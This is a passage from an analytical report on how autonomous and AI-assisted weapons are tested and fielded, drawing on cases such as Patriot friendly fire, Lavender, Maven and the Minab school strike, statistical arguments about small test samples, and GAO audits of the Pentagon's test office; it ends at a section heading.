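Testing has also become more operational. In April 2026 an Air Force unit that develops tactics led a series of YFQ-44A sorties alongside the usual test wing, according to Defence Industry Europe. In October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the air, but the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, simulated tasks or software (Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*).

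On another flight, the YFQ-44A switched between mission software from two companies, as Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* reported. This lets an air force replace a poor program without replacing the aircraft. But a clean test record applies only to the program tested on that aircraft, so testers would need to build a separate record for the other program.

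### Faults between the parts

Many of the failures that became public in 2025 and 2026 were unrelated to targeting. In August 2025 Reuters reported two accidents with Navy drone boats. That November, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* and The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* described failures of Anduril's products. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* gives the company's reply. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* covers the loss of a General Atomics jet.

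| Trial | What happened | Reported cause and fix | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost X reconnaissance drone, Germany, January 2025 | Spun out of control and crashed near soldiers | Rotor problem; Anduril says it fixed it | Video and company statement |
| Navy drone boats, May 2025 | More than a dozen rejected their inputs and stopped | Software fault; Anduril says it fixed it | Navy report that the Journal saw |
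| Navy drone boat under tow, mid-2025 | Accelerated suddenly and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water | Software failures and human error | Anonymous sources |
| Two Navy drone boats off California, July 2025 | One stalled and the other ran over it | Software failures and human error | Video; one anonymous source for the cause |
| Two Altius drones, Florida, November 2025 | One fell 8,000 feet and the other spiralled to the ground | Not public | Air Force test summary that Reuters saw |
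| YFQ-42A, April 2026 | Crashed shortly after take-off | Autopilot miscalculated weight and centre of gravity; General Atomics changed the software | Company statement |

The boat failures show how hard it is to combine products from several companies. The source told Reuters that the two accidents were partly due to poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. After the collision, the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind its product. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment.

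The loitering drone could fail in a similar way. If one company makes the drone and another makes the operator's tablet, each product could pass its own tests while an order to cancel an attack sometimes gets lost between them. A few dozen flights would probably reveal such a fault if it happened often, and the army should run these flights before it fits a warhead.

Stopping was not a safe response for the boats. In the May trial, they became a hazard to other vessels, so crews spent the night towing them to shore, according to the Journal's account in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Four sailors added safety warnings to a routine report, although the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The Maritime Executive (2025) describes video of the July collision, in which the second boat rode over the stalled one and apparently continued on its course. A loitering drone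 can usually avoid harm by not attacking, but it still has to come down somewhere when its battery runs out.

Human error is harder to assess because nobody has published what the boats' operators did wrong. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether the Navy needs better training or controls that are harder to misuse.

Anduril replied that it runs thousands of tests a year and that "we do fail … a lot". Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that people in the industry were looking for ways to knock the company down. The company has a point about testing, because a programme that never crashes a drone is probably flying in easy conditions, and Tate and Sparrow would give its clean record little weight. But Anduril had called the Altius battle-ready and sent hundreds to Ukraine, so at least some of these failures involved a product already in service.

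Anduril says the Altius has flown more than 2,000 hours, but Reuters could not find out how many test flights had failed. The hours alone don't show how reliable the drone is, because two crashes in that time would be a decent record for an expendable drone but 50 would not.

### Confident and wrong

The Air Force's experimental target recogniser came much closer to a targeting judgement. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* recounts Major General Daniel Simpson's 2021 description of it. The software first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor with a slanted view, then several using another sensor that looked almost straight down. With the second sensor it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own scores implied 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

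This is an anecdote from a well-placed official. Simpson did not say how many images were used or how the testers scored them, and the software is now years out of date. The failure is still plausible because it is a familiar kind of distribution shift, and the overconfidence matters more than the low accuracy. An army could set the loitering drone to attack only when its score is at least 0.9, expecting no more than one attack in ten to be a mistake. With software like this, about three in four would be mistakes, so the threshold would provide little protection.

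A small live trial could have caught the problem. Software that was really right 90% of the time would have only about a 1 in 43,000 chance of getting two or fewer of eight independent sightings right, so eight sightings from the new angle would have been enough to reject the claimed accuracy. Live trials are much better at exposing a bad recogniser than at certifying a good one, because showing that a repaired version makes very few mistakes might take thousands of sightings.

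Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 show a milder form of the same weakness. The image recognition in Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, Military Times reported. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The current software may do much better, but the comparison is useful because few of the other trials measured how well people did the same task.

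People may not catch the software's mistakes either. In a 2025 Air Force experiment, AI drafted plans of attack for officers to consider. An official quoted in Breaking Defense (2025) said some of its errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and concluded that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. But subtle errors take more expertise to notice than absurd ones. An operator who approves the drone's attacks near the town would have the same difficulty and less time, so a live trial should measure how many planted errors the operator rejects.

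### Somersaults and a fir tree

DARPA's Squad X programme developed a detector that was supposed to warn troops of people approaching. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day they tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked holding a stripped fir tree in front of him.

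Phil Root, a DARPA official, told this story to Scharre for the book *Four Battlegrounds*. His account is first-hand but anecdotal. Scharre also cautions that the result doesn't represent what AI could do even by 2023, and a modern detector would probably notice Marines hiding under a cardboard box. The more lasting lesson is that the Marines needed only a day to beat a detector trained over a week, using tactics that no engineer had put in the training data.

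The detector's mistakes were failures to spot people. In a weapon, such misses would usually mean failing to attack, but they could also endanger civilians. If the loitering drone used such a detector to count bystanders, it might miss people crawling from a damaged building or carrying mattresses over their heads. It would then underestimate the expected harm and attack when it should have held off.

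Testers could run the same contest in reverse, giving a group of soldiers a few days, some props and a prize for the first to get the drone to mark an ambulance as a tank. This would be cheap, and testers should record how many days the soldiers took.

### What a test range leaves out

Range staff clear people from the area before a live shot for safety, so the test excludes the people whose presence makes a targeting judgement difficult. CNAS recommends revising test safety rules for uncrewed systems, since no pilot is aboard to be hurt. That would let testers risk more aircraft, including in hard manoeuvres, but it would not let them fly live warheads over populated areas.

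A simulated shot avoids the danger of live fire and is often good enough for testing the targeting decision, but like shadow mode, it can't show the effects of an attack. A live shot at an empty building shows only the effects of that warhead on that building.

Small samples are a greater problem. The two uncrewed jets' first missile shots came more than four months apart. Even a cheap drone needs a range, a crew, vehicles and a day of suitable weather for each set of flights. Peacetime testers also have to keep strong jamming away from airliners and phone networks, so a drone may first encounter such jamming in combat. Reuters reported that the early Ghost drones Anduril sent to Ukraine struggled against Russian jamming of satellite navigation.

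Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from live trials. A government has good reasons not to tell an enemy which netting defeats its drone. But armed forces tend to announce successful shots while journalists uncover crashes, and neither reports how many trials took place. The Pentagon also publishes fewer of its test reports than it used to. Officials with the full record may be able to judge whether a weapon is ready, but outsiders mostly have to trust them.

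### Actors, mock towns and virtual crowds

Armies already train soldiers in mock towns with hired actors and use lasers to work out who would have shot whom. Testers could fly the unarmed drone over such a town while some actors surrender, others unload trucks and others pretend to be wounded. If everyone wears a tracker, the testers can compare the drone's estimate of how many people are in each building at any moment with the actual number.

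The actors would know that nobody was going to kill them, so they might surrender more calmly and clearly than a real tank crew. Mock towns also have little traffic. If 20 cars each drive past the drone 100 times, testers get 2,000 sightings, the same number as in an hour on the real ring road. But if sightings of the same car have a similarity of 0.5 on the earlier scale from 0 to 1, an invented figure, the 2,000 sightings give about as much information as 40 independent ones. Even if the drone made no errors, testers could only rule out rates of wrongful markings above about 1 in 14. Borrowing 200 different cars for ten passes each would be much more informative than driving the same 20 all week.

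Testers can also fly a real drone over an empty range while a computer adds virtual people and vehicles. The X-62A did something similar when it manoeuvred against a simulated threat on a later flight with Kendall aboard, according to the U.S. Air Force. This method lets testers include thousands of bystanders without endangering anyone. But if the computer sends the virtual objects' positions directly to the drone, the trial bypasses the camera, just as the Keyport trial bypassed the underwater vehicle's sonar. If the computer adds the objects to the video instead, the software may behave differently because they look artificial.

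Real aircraft still need safeguards against their own software during such trials. Lutz, Damico and colleagues, engineers at Johns Hopkins, consider the usual test-range methods inadequate for aircraft controlled by onboard autonomy. Their system adds an onboard watchdog that can take control if the autonomy breaks the safety limits. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists a similar technique, runtime assurance, among its test methods. Testers should record every time the watchdog takes over, because otherwise a drone that would have left the range five times without it could finish the day with no recorded faults.

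These methods would support the loitering drone's four stages to different degrees.

| Stage | Useful live trials | What they could support | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed reconnaissance over the desert | Real tanks, tractors, wrecks and decoys on an open range | Navigation, communication and basic identification | Rare mistakes and new decoys |
| Armed in the desert with approval; unarmed near the town | Live shots at empty vehicles; flights over a mock town in shadow mode | Obeying approvals and cancellations; finding common errors around people | How often rare errors occur in real traffic |
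| Attacks without approval in the desert; with approval near the town | Staged surrenders and jamming on the range; operators who receive planted errors in the mock town | Breaking off attacks; how well operators catch mistakes | Behaviour of frightened people and a determined enemy |
| Attacks without approval near the town | Mock town with actors, plus virtual crowds | Staying below a fixed limit on expected harm | Whether the drone weighs harm against military value correctly |

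Live trials could support a narrower approval for the last stage than the army might want. Testers could place actors in an apartment block with a tank beside it and check that the drone stays within the limit of 0.1 expected deaths. If the army wanted the drone to weigh those people against the value of an advance, the testers would still need a ruling from the panel of officers. More realistic images wouldn't resolve a disagreement like the one over four expected deaths.

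## What weapons in service have shown

Combat exposes weapons to the frightened people, heavy jamming and determined enemies that test ranges leave out. But it isn't a controlled experiment, so the evidence comes mostly from accident inquiries, leaks and manufacturers' claims. The systems also differ in which decisions they leave to people. The Patriot air-defence system can launch its missiles automatically. Many Ukrainian drones steer themselves only for the last stretch, towards a target that an operator has picked. Israel's Lavender and the American Maven supply information and possible targets to people who approve the strikes, but don't fire weapons, so their record is only indirect evidence about a weapon that attacks by itself.

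### Patriot's three friendly-fire incidents

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot fire units, each with a radar, launchers and a crew, to stop ballistic missiles. The units had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could protect themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of these engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did.

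Patriot units also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people, after the system classified one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, as Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported. The pilot took the battery for an enemy air-defence system and attacked it. A test that counted only Patriot's own shots would not have recorded this failure.

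The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes one of the shoot-downs in detail. Late on 22 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot battery's display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

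The crew therefore made the final decision. The British Board of Inquiry wrote that they were operating "autonomously", meaning without a direct link to their headquarters. Still, their decision added little to the software's classification. The US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence at what the software classified as an anti-radiation missile. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic".

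The Board of Inquiry named eight contributory factors, several of which had to coincide. Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to include a fighter descending to land. The Board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. If the crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

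Testers could have staged any one of these conditions fairly easily, but even a covering array might have missed this combination. The crew were also poorly prepared to catch the mistake, because their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms.

### A fault that exercises had already shown

Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot killed in the other shoot-down as Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy. The Defense Science Board reviewed all three incidents and found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had performed very poorly. It called this "not exactly a surprise", because the same thing had happened in many training exercises, and was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

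The task force mentions exercises, not formal tests, but an exercise with real crews and aircraft is close to operational testing. The exercises had revealed the fault, and the armed forces took the equipment to war anyway. A staged programme would fail in the same way if nobody had the authority or the will to act on what a stage revealed.

Commanders had a reason to field Patriot. Leaving it at home would have exposed troops to nine ballistic missiles when the coalition feared chemical warheads. But they could have added safeguards, such as narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles and the safe return corridors for aircraft that the task force later recommended. They could also have required crews to check with another unit before firing in self-defence, though this would have delayed the response to a real missile and needed better communications than the battery in Kuwait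 had.

It is less clear that a general fix to Mode 4 would have saved the Tornado. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, but the aircraft probably did not send one because of a power failure on board, which better codes or receivers would not have fixed. The task force also warned that the data were often too sparse to establish exactly why the incidents happened.

### 41,000 flights and nine missiles

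Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Defense Science Board concluded that the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this war. The loitering drone has the same problem near the town, where civilian vehicles greatly outnumber tanks.

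Patriot's two wrongful shoot-downs look very different depending on what they are compared with:

| Compared with | Number | Rate of wrongful shoot-downs |
|---|---|---|
| Possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units | Millions | At most about 1 in a million |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | About 1 in 20,500 |
| Ballistic missiles engaged and friendly aircraft shot down | 11 | 2 in 11 |

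A manufacturer could truthfully quote the first rate and a critic the last, but the middle one is the most useful to a pilot. At that rate, a test could easily have missed the problem. If each sortie carried an independent risk of 1 in 20,500, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had only about a 5% chance of producing a shoot-down.

The task force recommended giving operators more control. That is hard to do during a heavy missile attack, when a crew might have to judge several targets within the same minute. An army could let Patriot fire automatically only during such attacks and leave the decision to the crew at other times. It would then have to test both modes and whether crews switch between them at the right moment.

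### The crew of the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded it climbing. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and that crew members had misread or misreported its data while under stress and expecting an attack.

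The crew would have done better to trust the machine, at least on the aircraft's altitude, although Anderson and Waxman cite this case as an example of people trusting a machine over their own judgement. Aegis's design may have contributed to their mistake, because operators had to compare successive altitude readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing. A test of Aegis alone would have recorded a correct track, so testers could have found this weakness only by putting a crew under similar pressure and showing them an airliner.

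### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine often lose their radio link in the last few hundred metres, because of jamming or because they drop below the operator's line of sight. With terminal guidance, the operator marks a target on the video while the link still works, and software follows that target and steers the drone into it. Because a person has selected the target, such a drone is only semi-autonomous under the US definition.

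In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Units that had needed eight or nine drones per target often needed only one or two. These figures are estimates, not the results of a controlled trial. An improvement of that size is plausible because the software addresses a frequent cause of failure. But units may also give the drones with this software to their best pilots, or use them in better weather, in which case a simple comparison would overstate the software's effect.

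The success rate also depends on which drones are counted. If a unit launches 100 drones, 40 fail before they can lock on, and 45 of the other 60 hit, the success rate is 75% per lock but 45% per launch. Manufacturers will probably prefer the first figure, which is a fair measure of the guidance software, but a commander deciding how many drones to bring needs the second.

Manufacturers and military units do much of the counting. In Ukraine, units also upload video of their strikes for officials to check, and earn points they can spend on equipment. This is a better check than a company's word. However, the points reward successful strikes, so units have no reason to submit video of a strike on the wrong car. A drone's own video may also cut out before impact, so confirming a hit often requires video from a second drone.

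None of these rates measures a targeting judgement. If the operator marks an ambulance by mistake and the drone hits it, the guidance has worked as designed. The guidance can also cause a wrongful engagement, for instance if it loses a tank behind trees and starts tracking a tractor that comes out the other side. Finding out how often this happens requires recording hits on the wrong object separately from misses.

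Ukrainian developers get reports from the front within days and send back new software, which has led to an unplanned kind of staged fielding. A drone may first receive software that helps it hold its course without satellite navigation, then terminal guidance, then software that suggests targets on the screen. Each step uses experience from the one before, as in Porter and colleagues' scheme, but no evaluator has to approve the next step. Jamming creates much of the pressure to take that step, as Anderson and Waxman forecast in 2012.

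This process can improve hit rates quickly, because a miss is easy to notice and every unit wants fewer of them. It is much worse at finding wrongful engagements. If a version of the software makes 500 attacks before the next update, and investigators find none wrongful, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrongful attacks is still about 1 in 170. In practice, nobody can investigate every wreck behind enemy lines. Civilians have also fled much of the front line, so a good record there is weak evidence of how the software would perform in a town where people still live.

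A Ukrainian commander could fairly reply that waiting for better evidence would get soldiers killed. That is a strong argument for terminal guidance, which steers a weapon to a target a person has already chosen. It is a weaker argument for software that picks its own targets, because the hit rates don't measure how well the software would pick them.

### Lavender's sample check

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They describe software that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The software learned from data on known members, then looked for similar characteristics in the rest of the population. At its peak, it had marked 37,000 people as suspected militants.

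At first Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and concluded that it had marked about 90% of them correctly. Because of this result, the army let officers act on Lavender's output without examining the underlying intelligence, so the check was in effect a gate for reducing supervision.

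The sample was large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true rate was probably between about 7% and 13%, which would mean that roughly 2,400 to 5,000 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Abraham's sources said the army knew about errors on this scale. One of them said the army had no "zero errors" policy and treated mistakes statistically.

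The larger problem is that the result applied only to the threshold and definitions in use at the time. One officer told Abraham that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police and civil defence workers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the army marks 27,000 people at the tested threshold and 10% are errors. It then lowers the threshold and adds 10,000 people, half of them wrongly. The errors rise from 2,700 to 7,700, or 21% of the list, but officials can still quote the 90% accuracy found in the sample. Davidovic and Regan's rule that changes should trigger new tests would require one after the threshold was lowered, if the army treated that as a change.

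The 90% figure also depended on what the checkers counted as correct. A person who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative". Another source asked whether someone who helps Hamas without drawing a salary, or who has left it, is an operative. A checker who used a broad definition would have counted some civilians as correctly identified operatives. The figure therefore measured agreement with Israeli intelligence staff, and agreement with a court might have been lower.

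Abraham's sources say the remaining human check for junior suspects was to confirm that the target was a man. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each suspect. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. The check could not catch errors that arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, which the same officer said accounted for most of Lavender's errors.

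Identifying targets accurately would not have settled whether the strikes were proportionate. According to Abraham, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant during the first weeks. Even if every target was a Hamas fighter, a hundred strikes could have killed 1,500 civilians without exceeding the lower limit.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected much of this in a reply to the Guardian. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

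These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army mostly described its rules while the officers described what they did in the first weeks. A database that attaches a score to each person could also fit both descriptions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests the tools were used more for speed than for accuracy. But the army flatly denies predicting who is a militant, and outsiders can't check that denial without its records. Logs of how long analysts spent on each target and how many they rejected would show whether the independent examinations took place.

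One officer defended Lavender by saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The argument is reasonable, and grief probably does impair judgement. Testing it would require comparing Lavender's error rate with that of analysts working by hand on the same people, and neither side has published such a comparison.

### Maven and the school in Minab

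Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 sources of data and helps US staff plan and coordinate strikes. The public record of its use in the war with Iran consists mostly of counts of targets struck. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. These figures measure speed and don't show how many targets were wrong. Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 13 mistakes among 13,000 targets.

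On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The fullest account of how it happened is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

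The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the targeting data still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show a wall separating it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. A US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. Years later, staff entered the old classification into Maven, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

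Several checks that might have caught the error were missing or weak. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, leaving one person instead of ten at the command that ran the strikes, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Some staff expected Maven to warn them about outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials said it was unclear why.

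Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has an interest in saying so, but its denial is compatible with the officials' account. If nobody specified that Maven should detect stale records, it could pass verification without doing so. It would still fail validation, because its users needed it to detect them and believed that it did. Testers could have discovered the misunderstanding in an operational test with typical users, perhaps just by asking them what they expected the software to check.

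An ordinary accuracy test might have missed the fault. If testers had checked Maven's recommendation against the intelligence database, which listed the school as a military facility, they would have scored the recommendation as correct. To catch the error, they would have needed a source that didn't depend on the database, such as a recent satellite image. In an earlier Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, targeting experts suggested checking targets automatically against public sites such as Google Maps.

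Testers could also plant outdated records in an exercise and count how many the staff and software catch together. If 20 of 1,000 targets rest on outdated records and reviewers catch 90% of them, two wrong targets remain. If haste cuts that share to 50%, ten remain. Such an exercise would show how many errors time pressure adds, which a count of targets struck can't show. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, though the number it missed would be more informative.

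In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the attack and that it was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said that the United States had acted on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg instead emphasised the outdated classification. Both accounts could be true, but they would call for different tests, because a map can show that a building is a school but not whether a commander is inside.

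The Pentagon has not published its own findings. The officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been almost complete for several months. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report was still unpublished on 27 November, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). Earlier that week, an Iranian civil court held the first hearing in a compensation claim by victims' relatives.

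People approved the strike on the school in Minab, but an autonomous weapon could make the same mistake if it relied on the same data. The loitering drone might never attack a building on its list of protected sites, as its specification requires, and still attack a school that opened after the list was compiled.

### Which mistakes get counted

Combat records are uneven partly because armies investigate some deaths much more thoroughly than others. For the Tornado, British investigators had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from both countries' personnel, and the US Army cooperated. The coalition also knew how many sorties its aircraft had flown. Nobody carried out a comparable investigation for each person Lavender marked, and the families in Minab are still waiting for the American findings.

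| Case | Who or what chose the target | What someone has counted | Who determined what the target was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Software classified it; in the Tornado case, the crew fired | Sorties, missiles and friendly aircraft shot down | Military investigators |
| Ukrainian terminal guidance | Usually an operator | Estimated hits | Manufacturers, units and officials who watch strike video |
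| Lavender | Software, with a brief check by officers, by Abraham's account | People marked, and errors in one sample | Israeli intelligence staff |
| Maven in the Iran war | People, using software and stored intelligence | Targets struck | For Minab, journalists, UN investigators and an unpublished Pentagon inquiry |

This makes it nearly impossible to compare systems. A military inquiry that finds two errors may be evidence of good record-keeping as much as of a bad weapon, and an army that never visits the sites it has struck could report no wrongful engagements.

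Even a complete list of strikes would leave out the occasions when a system correctly did not fire. Imagine that two drones each attack 20 tanks and one tractor. Their strike records are identical, but if the first saw 2,000 civilian vehicles in all and the second saw 50, the first wrongly attacked 1 in 2,000 and the second 1 in 50. An army could tell them apart only if it also logged the vehicles that each drone saw and did not attack. Patriot's sortie count partly fills this gap, because on nearly all of those 41,000 flights no Patriot fired at a friendly aircraft.

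Collecting such logs would not be very expensive, since the software already processes every object it detects. Checking them would be harder, because analysts would need to investigate a random sample of both the vehicles the drone attacked and those it ignored, in places where people may still be fighting. Someone outside the unit would also have to see the results, because a commander who orders a strike has little reason to look for evidence that it was wrongful.

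## What audits say about testing in practice

On 30 June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported that the Pentagon's operational test office had become less able to oversee weapon tests. The armed services run most of those tests, while the office gives them guidance, oversees the testing of weapons on its list, and reports to Congress each year. It also decides much of what retesting an autonomous weapon needs after a change. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) to Defense Secretary Hegseth.

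### A smaller test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Only 106 of the 126 were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office has since regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) includes these figures, in which the totals also count posts outside the five areas:

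| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four. This ratio is rough because some posts are administrative and the count leaves out military staff.

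Not all of the 92 removals are a cause for concern. Some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee some. The last reason is the hardest to assess from outside, because an understaffed office has an incentive to decide that more programmes don't need oversight.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Military Times mentions gaps in electronic warfare expertise. A tester who knows little about jamming might accept a trial of the loitering drone in which the jammer was far too weak. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when the Pentagon stopped a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the data. A staged programme would be hard to run during such a gap because it depends on comparing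 new results with old ones.

Weapons fielded through a faster route may get no oversight from the office. The middle tier of acquisition lets the services skip many of the usual steps for prototypes and quick purchases, and an army would want to buy a weapon like a cheap new drone this way. In February 2026 the office's oversight list included 15 of about 110 such efforts, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. The services may still have tested the other 95 or so well, but staff warned GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some of the operational and live-fire testing that the law requires.

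GAO identified a risk but did not prove that a defective weapon had reached troops. Its figures for posts and programmes are reliable. The claim that weapons may arrive with undocumented shortfalls comes from the office's own staff, who know the work best but also have an interest in getting their colleagues back. A better test of that claim would be to choose ten of the removed programmes at random, examine them as closely as the office used to, and count the faults the services had missed.

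The audit also did not examine how anyone tests targeting judgements. A fully staffed office could still approve a trial that counted only hits on tanks. An independent office helps mostly because its findings are hard to ignore. Without that pressure, known faults can go uncorrected, as those in the Mode 4 identification system did before the Iraq war. The 2025 cuts also abolished the office's senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly level with two-star generals. More junior officials can report the same faults, but will find it harder to delay a general's weapon.

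### The case for the cuts

Hegseth wrote that the office performed redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. The argument about duplication is reasonable, because the Army and the Air Force have their own operational test organisations and the Pentagon's office often reviews work that other professional testers have already done. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

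The argument about speed is stronger. In November 2025 Hegseth told an audience at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon would accept more failed purchases so that troops spend less time without the weapons they need. Soldiers under nightly drone attack can be in more danger from waiting six months for a weapon than from using a mediocre one.

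GAO also wants faster testing. In a December 2025 audit of test policy, it recommended bringing testers into programmes earlier, getting continuous input from users, and testing in repeated rounds with digital twins. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Senator Warren's office, it had addressed none of them by 12 August 2026.

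The Pentagon's case lacks published evidence. Congress ordered a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but by May 2026 the deadline had passed without one. The projected saving is about 0.02% of the Pentagon's proposed $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027, so the case for the cuts depends mainly on speed. To judge that case, Congress would need to know how many months the office had added to programmes and how many serious faults it had found. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought the cuts could speed up fielding but would remove a critical independent check.

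The services' own tests may well be enough for a new truck. Duplication is more useful for a weapon that selects its own targets, because few people know how to test one and the service that wants it has a reason to stop looking for faults. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its statutory work, and in June 2026 the office was still analysing how many people it would need.

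### Test reports behind a login

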